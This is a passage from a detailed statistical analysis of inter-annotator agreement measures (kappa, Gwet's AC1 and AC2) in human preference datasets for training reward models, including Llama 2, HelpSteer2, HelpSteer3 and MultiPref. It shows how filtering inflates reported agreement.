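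The three-option table rebuilt from the Birmingham study shows how much the chance model matters. The students' labels were 43% A, 20% "no preference" and 37% B, so Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) is 0.638. Chance agreement for AC1 is half of that, 0.319. Observed agreement is 0.59, so AC1 is 0.40.

Quadratic weights give 0.75 credit when one student chose a response and the other had no preference. This raises observed agreement from 0.59 to 0.755, but it also raises T from 3 to 6, which doubles chance agreement to 0.638. AC2 is therefore (0.755 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638) = 0.32. The table compares the two families of coefficients on the same labels (author's own calculation).

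| Credit for a near miss | Kappa | AC1 or AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact match) | 0.358 | 0.398 |
| 0.5 (linear weights) | 0.373 | 0.359 |
| 0.75 (quadratic weights) | 0.385 | 0.323 |
| 1 (soft agreement) | 0.403 | 0.256 |

Each increase in credit raises kappa and lowers AC2. The difference comes from T, which depends only on the weights, not on how often the students used each label. Of the nine combinations of two labels, four are near misses and two are reversals, so near misses account for most of the partial credit that AC2 allows for chance. Kappa instead uses the proportions in which the students chose the labels. They seldom chose "no preference", so random labelling in those proportions would produce near misses and reversals about equally often, at 32% each. If the students had used the three labels equally often, the two coefficients would have been identical under any weights.

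This removes a useful diagnostic. A fall in kappa after weighting is a sign of unusually wide mismatches, but AC2 can fall without them, as it does for these labels.

### Objections to the chance model

Gwet supports AC1 with a simulation in which 95% of people have the trait and each of two raters guesses 5% of the time. On average, AC1 fell short of the true reliability by less than 1%, and kappa by 32% to 39%. But the simulated raters followed Gwet's own model, in which a rater who doesn't guess is always right. The simulation therefore shows that AC1 works well if raters behave this way, but not whether real raters do.

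Annotators who compare AI responses often don't fit Gwet's model, in which two raters who are both certain cannot disagree because each is certain of the correct answer. Two annotators may confidently choose opposite responses because they put different principles first. Under the model, such disagreement can only come from guessing.

Under the model, lopsided labels also imply that raters seldom guess, but habit can make labels lopsided too. Suppose two annotators ignore the text and independently choose the response on the left 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.53 (author's calculation). A reward model could learn nothing from these labels about which response is better, so kappa is more useful here.

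If developers randomise the order of responses and annotators have no such habit, A and B will be about equally common. The paradox then hardly arises, and AC1 has no advantage over kappa in Gwet's own analysis. AC1 is also most biased when the labels are equally common. If two raters each guess 35% of the time, the true reliability under Gwet's model is 0.59, while AC1 and kappa are both 0.42.

Landis and Koch's bands don't apply to Llama 2's scores either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using them with AC1, and the same caution applies to AC2.

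The range also doesn't show how often Meta's annotators preferred opposite responses. The passage that reports it doesn't specify the weights or give a reversal rate. If the weights were quadratic and all seven labels equally common, an AC2 of 0.37 would correspond to a typical (root mean square) gap between two annotators of 2.2 steps on the scale, and 0.55 to 1.9 steps (author's own calculation). Two annotators who are two steps apart could prefer the same response with different strength, or they could prefer opposite responses.

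### Why recent studies choose AC2

Studies published in 2026 still choose Gwet's coefficients mainly because of lopsided labels. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark for chemical reasoning, gives the fullest explanation. Its quality ratings cluster near the top of a five-point scale, with averages of about 4.5. According to the paper, weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha then "subtract an inflated chance term" and can come out low even when the ratings are nearly identical. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) makes the same case for AC1 on yes-or-no items and AC2 on ordinal ones. Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual QA*, preferred AC2 because alpha can mislead when ratings are skewed. Their annotators rated mentoring advice, and AC2 ranged from 0.35 to 0.43 across the quality measures.

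*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, and *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) also use AC1 because of lopsided labels, and the latter reports it beside raw agreement. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) simply follows earlier studies in using AC2 and reports an average of 0.72 between human raters.

*ChemExplain* adds that AC2 estimates chance agreement from the observed ratings. Kappa and alpha do too, but their estimates rise as ratings cluster, while AC2's falls. In the extreme case where two raters each toss a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every item, kappa is 0 and AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.94 (author's own calculation). Their scores are never more than a point apart, so a high value is reasonable if the aim is to confirm that every item is good. But the scores contain no information about which items are better than others, which is what a reward model has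 to learn.

All four studies that used AC2 asked people to rate items on a quality scale, where most items can be good. In a comparison, "A is much better" and "B is much better" are equally likely to be right if the order of the two items is random. The reason these studies give for using AC2 is therefore much weaker for preference labels, except where most labels are "about the same".

### Closely matched responses lower agreement

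Touvron and colleagues found lower AC2 scores when the two models had similar win rates. Agreement was near the bottom of the range when the largest Llama 2 chat model faced ChatGPT, which it beat on 36% of prompts, tied on 31.5%, and lost to on the remaining 32.5%. Agreement was near the top when the 34-billion-parameter model faced Falcon 40B, which it beat more than 75% of the time.

The most likely reason is that close comparisons are harder. Suppose annotators pick the better response 90% of the time when the difference is clear and 60% of the time when it is small. If their errors are independent, two annotators will agree on 82% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones. With A and B equally common, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64 on the clear pairs and 0.04 on the close ones. Both coefficients would be 0.52 if 80% of the pairs in a sample were clear, and 0.16 if 20% were. The annotators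 are equally skilled in both cases, so the coefficients depend on the difficulty of the pairs as well as the skill of the annotators.

Similar win rates don't guarantee close pairs, because two models could each win half the prompts by a wide margin. But Meta's training data, a separate set of more than a million comparisons, supports the explanation more directly, since annotators agreed more often when one response was distinctly better. The reward model for helpfulness also matched the annotator's choice on 80.7% of pairs labelled "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those labelled "negligibly better" or unsure.

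AC2 itself may have widened the gap between the model comparisons. Annotators saw the responses in random order, but the researchers could have recoded the labels by model before calculating agreement. In their passage on reliability, the researchers do not say whether they did. After recoding, a clear winner makes the labels lopsided, which raises Gwet's coefficients even if annotators agree no more often. If two annotators prefer the same response in 70% of pairs, AC1 rises from 0.40 when each model gets half the votes to 0.56 when one model gets 80% of them, while kappa falls from 0.40 to 0.06 (author's own calculation).

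The mix of pairs also changes as models improve. Meta collected its training comparisons in 14 weekly batches and used newer versions of Llama 2 to write the responses in later batches. The share of pairs labelled "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, while the share labelled "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good responses. A developer who tracks agreement from batch to batch could therefore blame annotators for a drop caused by better models. Having annotators relabel a fixed set of pairs alongside each new batch would help to distinguish the two causes.

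## HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3: weighted kappa before and after filtering

NVIDIA deliberately changed the mix of clear and close pairs, which had affected agreement unintentionally in Meta's evaluation. For its public HelpSteer datasets, researchers led by Zhilin Wang had several people label each item, set aside outlying labels, and then dropped the items on which the remaining labels still conflicted. In their 2024 dataset of comparisons, quadratic kappa was 0.489 before this filtering and 0.878 after it. Both figures are correct, but the second describes labels that the researchers selected for agreeing with one another.

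### Ratings in HelpSteer2

The practice began with *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), in which about 1,000 US annotators scored single responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

Quadratic weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. The researchers then clarified the guidelines with their vendor, Scale AI, kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and removed annotators who were untrusted or consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. They then dropped the roughly 10% of items whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

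| Attribute | At first | After quality control | After dropping wide spreads | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

In the last step, the researchers chose which items to drop based on helpfulness alone. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which nearly duplicates helpfulness. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness. If the dropped items had just been rated carelessly, agreement on verbosity should have risen more. Most of the gain from this step therefore comes from selecting items on the same attribute that kappa then measures.

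The earlier rise is harder to interpret because clearer guidelines can make annotators agree more, but keeping only the three closest ratings also raises measured agreement, even if the annotators' opinions are no closer. Weighted kappa for verbosity rose by 0.19 at that stage, so the quality control probably improved the ratings to some extent.

Wang and colleagues preferred Cohen's kappa to Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha because they had many annotators, few of whom had rated the same set of responses. This is an odd reason, since alpha allows the annotators to change and Cohen's kappa was designed for the same two annotators throughout, but the choice probably made little difference to the result.

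### Three steps from 0.489 to 0.878

The HelpSteer2 annotators compared the responses while rating them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The researchers left out zero, which would have meant a tie, to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior". Annotators could declare both responses invalid, and the researchers excluded those labels.

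The guidelines told annotators to choose "slightly better" when the responses differed only in minor ways or in matters of taste, not in correctness or in following instructions. If everything else was equal, annotators were to prefer the shorter response. "Much better" was for cases such as one correct answer and one incorrect one.

The labels as collected had a quadratic kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. In their example, four people give −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. The filtering removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843.

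Next they averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number. For example, labels of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero. Pairs that rounded to zero made up 22% of the remainder. Dropping them raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original number.

### What random labels would score

A high kappa after filtering is evidence of consensus only if labels without any consensus would score much lower. In the extreme case, three annotators ignore the responses and each pick one of the six options at random. The 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible triples of labels are then equally likely, and kappa before filtering is zero.

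The spread rule keeps a triple if its labels are at most 2 points apart. All 27 triples made up of −3, −2 and −1 qualify, as do all 27 made up of 1, 2 and 3. Triples with both negative and positive labels qualify only if every label is −1 or 1, which adds six more. The rule keeps 60 of the 216 possible triples, or 28%.

In the 54 triples on one side, the squared difference between two labels averages 4/3. In each of the six mixed triples, two of the three pairs of labels are −1 against 1, with a squared difference of 4, and the third pair matches, so the average is 8/3. The observed disagreement is

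Dₒ = (54 × 4/3 + 6 × 8/3) / 60 = 88/60 = 1.47

Chance disagreement depends on how often each label occurs among the survivors. Of the 180 surviving labels, −1 and 1 account for 36 each and the other four for 27 each. The average label is 0 and the average squared label is

2 × (36 × 1 + 27 × 4 + 27 × 9) / 180 = 4.3

Two labels drawn independently differ by twice this on average, so Dₑ = 8.6. Quadratic kappa is 1 − 1.47/8.6 = 0.83.

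The six mixed triples average −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the last step removes them. Dₒ is then 4/3 and Dₑ is 28/3, so kappa is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. After filtering, the purely random ratings are distributed like those of the artificial pair of annotators who always choose the same side and pick a strength at random.

| | Random labels, three annotators | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|
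| Kappa, all labels | 0.00 | 0.489 |
| Kappa after the spread rule | 0.83 | 0.843 |
| Kappa after dropping zero averages | 0.86 | 0.878 |
| Pairs left after the spread rule | 28% | about 90% |
| Pairs left at the end | 25% | about 70% |

Extra annotators make the problem worse. With four random labels, at least one set of three passes the spread rule on 67% of pairs. With five, every pair passes, because at least three labels must fall on the same side, where labels are at most 2 points apart. If the researcher keeps the three labels with the smallest squared differences, five random labels per pair produce a kappa of about 0.89 (author's own calculation).

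### Label values and list positions

In these results, the distance between two labels is the difference between their values, so −1 and 1 are two units apart. The spread rule in HelpSteer2-Preference also uses these values, as the example with a spread of 4 shows, but the software that computes kappa may not.

For quadratic kappa, Wang and colleagues cite *cohen_kappa_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. In Debian's copy of the source code, *_classification.py*, the function measures the distance between labels by sorting them, numbering them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and squaring the differences between those numbers. The labels' own values affect only their order. The calculation is the same in GitVerse's copy.

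By default, the function includes only labels that occur in the data. Nobody could choose 0 in HelpSteer2-Preference, so −1 and 1 are adjacent in the list and count as one unit apart instead of two. A user can restore the original distances by giving the function a list of labels that includes 0.

| | Distance by value | Distance by position |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from −1 to 1 | 4 | 1 |
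| Squared distance from 1 to 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Random labels after the spread rule | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Random labels after dropping zero averages | 0.86 | 0.77 |

For random labels, measuring distance by position lowers the observed disagreement after the spread rule from 1.47 to 1.27, because slight reversals now count for less. But it lowers chance disagreement more, from 8.6 to 5.3, because the two sides of the scale are closer together. Kappa therefore falls, from about 0.89 to 0.82 for five random annotators.

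Wang and colleagues explain that quadratic weights penalise −3 against 3 much more than −1 against 1, which is true whether distance is measured by label value or by position on the scale. Their published figures suggest that they used position. Kappa rose from 0.843 to 0.878 when they removed only the pairs whose labels averaged zero, which contain only the labels −1 and 1. Adding 22% of such pairs back to a dataset with a kappa of 0.878 lowers it to about 0.80 if a slight reversal carries a penalty of 4, and to about 0.84, close to the published 0.843, if the penalty is 1 (author's own calculation, which estimates the label frequencies from the published mean, standard deviation and share of slight preferences).

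The right benchmark for NVIDIA's filtered figures is therefore probably 0.76 to 0.77 with three annotators, not 0.83 to 0.86. The real labels score higher than noise under the same filter, but by far less than a reader who takes zero as the baseline would assume.

One argument for treating −1 and 1 as neighbours is that annotators could not record a tie and the guidelines told them to break ties by length, so two people who saw no real difference could end up on opposite sides. Their opinions would differ only mildly. But a plain Bradley-Terry reward model uses only which response was preferred, so a disagreement between −1 and 1 matters more for training it than one between 1 and 3, which distance by position penalizes four times as heavily.

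### The final kappa measures only strength

The spread rule never removes a pair on which the three retained annotators chose the same response, since labels of 1 and 3 are only 2 points apart. Because the scale has no zero, the rule removes a pair exactly when the retained annotators chose different responses and at least one of them expressed more than a slight preference. These diverging preferences remained in 10% of the pairs even after the researchers had set aside the most discordant labels.

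In the remaining pairs where annotators disagree on direction, their preferences are all slight, and the average rounds to zero. The next filtering step removes these pairs, so the retained annotators agree on direction in all 7,118 pairs that are left. Direction-only kappa is therefore 1 by construction, whatever the annotators originally thought, and the published kappa of 0.878 can only reflect how closely they agree on strength.

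The quadratic kappa of 0.878 does suggest some agreement on strength. The published statistics imply that roughly 43% of the final preferences are slight, 36% are "better" and 21% are "much better". If annotators who chose the same response had picked strengths at random in these proportions, quadratic kappa by position would be 0.74 (author's own calculation). The actual value is a little over halfway from 0.74 to 1, but some of the difference must come from keeping the closest three labels when there were more than three.

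### Better evidence of consensus

The original labels were more than noise, since their raw kappa was 0.489 and random labels have a raw kappa of zero. The share of pairs that survived filtering also rules out noise, provided the comparison allows for the number of annotators. HelpSteer2 had an average of 3.41 annotators per item, so if every item had either three or five, about a fifth had five. With that mix, random labels would pass the spread rule on 43% of pairs, and about 40% of pairs would remain after all filtering. In the real data, about 90% passed and 70% remained (author's own calculation).

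The same percentages put an upper limit on agreement about direction. Before the researchers dropped any pairs, the three closest labels were split on about 30% of them. When three labels split two to one, two of the three possible pairings conflict, so two retained annotators chose opposite responses about 20% of the time, which corresponds to a direction-only kappa of about 0.60. The figure for all the labels must be lower, because the researchers set aside the labels that agreed least with the rest.

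The direction-only kappa would be lower, but how much lower depends on assumptions. If annotators' impressions of the difference between two responses were normally distributed, a raw quadratic kappa of 0.489 would correspond to a direction-only kappa of roughly 0.35, and two annotators would choose the same response on about two thirds of pairs (author's own calculation).

The raw value is also fairer to compare with other studies. The Birmingham students reached a weighted kappa of 0.43 with preference strength included. NVIDIA's annotators, who had detailed guidelines, training and professional supervision, reached 0.489 before filtering. The scales and the responses differed, so the gap of 0.06 could have several causes. But comparing 0.43 with the filtered value of 0.878 would wrongly suggest that professional annotators had almost eliminated disagreement.

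### HelpSteer3-Preference

The following year, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same procedure to a larger and more varied collection. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science and engineering questions needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed work experience as software engineers, and those who judged languages other than English had to be fluent in them. Three to five annotators again judged each pair, choosing from the same six preference strengths. The researchers kept the three labels closest to one another for each pair and excluded the pair if these were more than 2 points apart. They also excluded a pair if any annotator marked it as having no valid response.

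The result was 40,476 pairs with a quadratic kappa of 0.890.

| Subset | Pairs | Quadratic kappa | Standard deviation of overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and engineering | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |
| All | 40,476 | 0.890 | 1.95 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as strong reliability and credit strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming annotators, and the filtering of outliers and contested pairs. The first two reasons are plausible, but filtering alone could produce most of the figure. Random labels from five annotators per pair would score 0.82 by position and 0.89 by value after the same selection of labels. Separating the effect of better annotators from that of the filter would require the raw kappa and the share of pairs dropped, and the passage on reliability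 gives neither.

The comparison with the earlier dataset is also uneven. The 2025 paper's table lists HelpSteer2-Preference with 9,125 pairs and a kappa of 0.878. Those 9,125 pairs include ones with an average of zero, but the 2024 paper reports 0.878 only after dropping them. With them included, kappa was 0.843. If 0.890 covers all 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, which also include zero averages, then kappa rose by 0.047 between the datasets, not 0.012.

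The lower kappa for the multilingual subset doesn't show that its annotators agreed less. The multilingual labels cluster near the middle of the scale, which reduces the disagreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. Based on the published standard deviations and kappas, the average squared gap between two retained labels is about 0.91 in the multilingual subset and 0.93 in the general one when distance is measured by the labels' numeric values. The multilingual gap is also no larger when distance is measured by the labels' positions on the scale (author's own calculation).

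A company called Translated managed the multilingual annotators, while Scale AI managed the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to make stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar responses. If the first explanation is right, a vendor can raise quadratic kappa by encouraging annotators to use the ends of the scale, even if they don't agree more often on which response is better.

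According to NVIDIA's dataset page, each pair comes with the individual preferences of up to three annotators. Researchers can therefore recompute kappa by value or by position and count the slight splits in direction. They can't recover the raw kappa, because the dataset omits up to two labels per pair and all the pairs that failed the spread rule.

### The case for filtering

The filter was meant to produce good training data, and it is defensible for that purpose. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid training on pairs where they couldn't confidently estimate which response people prefer. A developer who trains on a single preferred response per pair has to choose a winner even when the annotators split two to one, and the reward model then learns from that choice as if it were unanimous. Leaving out the pair avoids teaching the model a preference that another three annotators might reverse.

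The researchers also tested the filter on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their model reached 93.7% with filtering, 92.7% when they put back the pairs with a wide spread, and 92.3% when they also used all the annotations. The differences are small but consistent with the claim that contested labels add more noise than information. However, every item on RewardBench has one response designated as better, so it can't measure what a model loses by training without pairs on which people disagree.

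If a developer deletes pairs that divided annotators, the model has no examples of nearly equal responses to train on and may learn to separate responses more sharply than people do. The developer could avoid this by keeping those pairs and training on the proportion of annotators who preferred each response.

Filtering can also lose the views of a consistent minority. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the HelpSteer2 paper that annotators can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" and not only because they misunderstood the task. They chose a threshold of 2 points as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. But they applied it only after selecting the three closest labels, which can hide serious disagreement. Suppose five annotators give −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2, which fall within the threshold and average to 2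 after rounding. The dataset then shows three annotators in close agreement that Response 2 is better, although two of the five thought Response 1 was much better.

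## MultiPref: annotators who strongly prefer opposite responses

NVIDIA's filters removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied those pairs in *Diverging Preferences*. They released the individual labels for two datasets that had previously been public only with combined labels. One is HelpSteer2 with the excluded items put back. The other is MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses, mostly to requests from real users.

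Four people judged each pair in MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to train reward models, two were experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Each annotator could rate either response as slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. About 26% of the labels are ties. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues calculated preferences from the difference between each annotator's helpfulness scores for the two responses. They treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

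| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

HelpSteer2 has a higher kappa than MultiPref and fewer diverging pairs, where annotators prefer opposite responses and at least one preference is more than slight. But annotators held significant preferences on both sides in 63% of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs, against 28% of MultiPref's (author's own calculation), so the dataset with the higher kappa has more of the worst conflicts. This may be partly because a two-point gap between separate scores is easier to reach than an explicit judgment that one response is significantly better. A dataset can also have a high kappa if one response is clearly better in many pairs, even when annotators seriously disagree on a sizeable minority.

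These percentages are not comparable with the 19% reversal rate in the Birmingham study, where only two people judged each pair, because disagreement is more likely with more annotators. If each annotator independently picks the less popular response 10% of the time, two annotators conflict on 18% of pairs, but at least two out of four conflict on 34%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reanalysed MultiPref and found annotators on opposite sides in 45.6% of pairs. Two annotators chosen at random from each group of four would conflict on between 8% and 30% of pairs, depending on how each group divided (author's own calculation). This range includes the Birmingham figure.

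### A conflict that partial credit hides

Suppose two annotators use a four-point scale without ties. On half the pairs, one response is clearly better, and both annotators give it the extreme label. A and B are the better response equally often. On the other half, each annotator picks "A slightly" or "B slightly" at random, so they choose opposite sides on a quarter of all pairs.

The two slight labels are neighbours on this scale, so each conflict has a squared distance of 1 and the observed disagreement is 0.25. Because all four labels are equally common, two labels drawn at random have an average squared distance of 2.5. Quadratic kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/2.5 = 0.90. Exact-match kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 0.67, and direction-only kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.50 = 0.50.

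When annotators choose opposite responses, a reward model trained only on which response they preferred receives contradictory labels. On another quarter of the pairs, the annotators chose the same slight preference by chance, and without data on the strength of preferences, the model cannot distinguish these pairs from those with a clear winner. A third of the apparent agreement about which response is better is due to chance.

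The result is more extreme if the two annotators always disagree on the close pairs, for instance because one likes short answers and the other long ones.

| | Close pairs labelled at random | Close pairs always labelled oppositely |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same side chosen | 75% | 50% |
| Direction-only kappa | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Exact-match kappa | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic kappa, four options | 0.90 | 0.80 |
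| Quadratic kappa, five options with the tie unused | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the second column, quadratic kappa on the four-point scale reaches Krippendorff's threshold for reliable data, although the annotators choose the same side no more often than chance. But direction-only kappa understates how useful these labels are. The contradictory labels cancel out, and a reward model could still learn from the half of the pairs on which both annotators see a clear winner.

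The last row applies to MultiPref's scale, which has a tie between the two slight labels, so they are two steps apart. The extra distance lowers quadratic kappa to 0.80, which is still well above the direction-only figure of 0.50.

MultiPref doesn't fit this pattern. Annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs, and 39% of pairs had diverging preferences, so only about 7% of pairs had a conflict between slight preferences alone. Most conflicts involved at least one significant preference, which quadratic weights penalise heavily. The squared distance is 4 between two opposite slight preferences, 9 between a slight preference and an opposite significant one, and 16 between two opposite significant preferences. The low kappa of 0.268 is a reasonable sign of conflict. Partial credit is more likely to hide conflict in data with the strong disagreements already removed, such as the filtered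 HelpSteer datasets.

### What annotators disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why preferences diverged. They identified ten causes and grouped them into four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the scheme consistently.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
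| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160 in each column because a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. In HelpSteer2, a user wrote an underspecified prompt asking the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one response the model described itself as a robust, scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command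 prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

The three researchers agreed moderately well on the causes. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha with the MASI distance, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Partial credit is easy to justify here because a researcher who blames verbosity alone largely agrees with one who blames verbosity and format.

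Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, since more than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Even the "errors" class refers to mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which one annotator may miss or consider less serious than another. Only missing a mistake is clearly an annotator error.

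The taxonomy shows that sensible people could have disagreed about these pairs, but not why they did. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not interview the annotators. Nearly any two responses differ in length or format, so a careless label could look like a difference of taste. Classifying pairs on which annotators agreed would have been a useful control. If differences in verbosity were just as common among those pairs, they would explain little of the disagreement. The frequencies are also rough, because with 50 pairs a share of 14% has a 95% interval from about 7% to 26%.

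### Tastes or unreliable annotators

Later work on MultiPref provides better evidence against careless labelling. Annotators also compared the two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted each annotator's overall choice from these judgments. Under their rule, a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and there is no prediction when the criteria conflict.

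On 2,707 comparisons, the annotator's overall choice contradicted the winner under their own criterion judgments only 0.6% of the time. Someone who answered the overall question at random would have done so about half the time. When Pan and colleagues replaced the annotator's criterion judgments with the average of the other three annotators' judgments, the rate rose to 28.8%. Using just one other annotator's judgments raised it by a similar amount, so averaging did not cause the increase.

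Annotators may have picked a favourite first and then filled in the criteria to match. But if they judged the criteria sincerely, different priorities cannot fully explain their disagreement. A response that wins on some criteria and loses on none wins overall under any positive weighting of the criteria. Annotators who contradict each other on such pairs must therefore disagree about which response is more helpful or truthful.

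Using expert annotators does not eliminate disagreement either. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of these reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers had the same tastes. If the four annotators were interchangeable, a two-against-two split would put both experts on the same side a third of the time.

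Jha also sorted the pairs by the difference in quality between the two models that wrote the responses. If most disagreement were due to mistakes on hard comparisons, it should have been rarer when one model was much better. With ties broken by a fixed rule, the expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of pairs between closely matched models and 51% of pairs between the most unequal ones. In Meta's results for Llama 2, by contrast, agreement was higher when one model clearly won. But a model's average quality is only a rough guide to the quality of any single response, and Jha compared groups of annotators, not individuals.

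Other researchers treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated each MultiPref annotator's reliability and used it in training, and the resulting models scored better on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated an average reliability of 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, most annotators' estimates were between 0.5 and 0.8, and the very low ones belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

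These reliability scores have to be inferred from the labels because there is no independent record of the right answer. A careful annotator who consistently prefers shorter answers than most people do can therefore look unreliable. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 do not show whether weighting by reliability removes mistakes or suppresses a minority view, because the benchmark uses an AI judge that may share the majority's tastes.

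### Labels that record no stable preference

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators sometimes have no preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many respondents' answers to a policy question were essentially unrelated to their answers to the same question months later. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice, and from measurement artifacts, such as misreading the task.

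The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses from 1 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

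The 57% figure for non-attitudes applies only to repeated scores that were already inconsistent, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified no others. They say that the overall prevalence of non-attitudes remains unknown. Their definition of a non-attitude also refers to content that offers no plausible basis for a preference, so the definition itself partly accounts for the finding that trivial greetings produced non-attitudes while contested topics mostly produced constructed preferences. Scores on a 1-to-100 scale are also prone to inconsistency that a direct comparison might avoid.

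There is some evidence of the same problem in comparisons. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs again. Their "slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs labelled "much better". If slight preferences are often this unstable, the random choices in the hidden-conflict example are realistic, and partial credit correctly treats a slight reversal as minor, but the training data still contains the contradiction.

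*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a much smaller difference in HelpSteer3. Strong preferences among the other annotators predicted the direction of a withheld annotator's label only 3.65 percentage points better than weak preferences did. However, NVIDIA had already dropped the pairs that had both a strong preference and an opposing one, so there was little disagreement left to predict.

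Zhang and colleagues' definition of diverging preferences excludes conflicts in which every preference is slight. This probably removes many non-attitudes, but not all, because a conflict counts if even one preference in it is firm. Detecting the rest would require repeated judgments from the same people, which the Birmingham study also lacked. Even repeated judgments can miss differences in interpretation, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, but may be answering a different question from one who takes it to mean "supportive".

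Discarding unstable labels is not neutral either. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether excluding them improves reward models.

### Reward models on contested pairs

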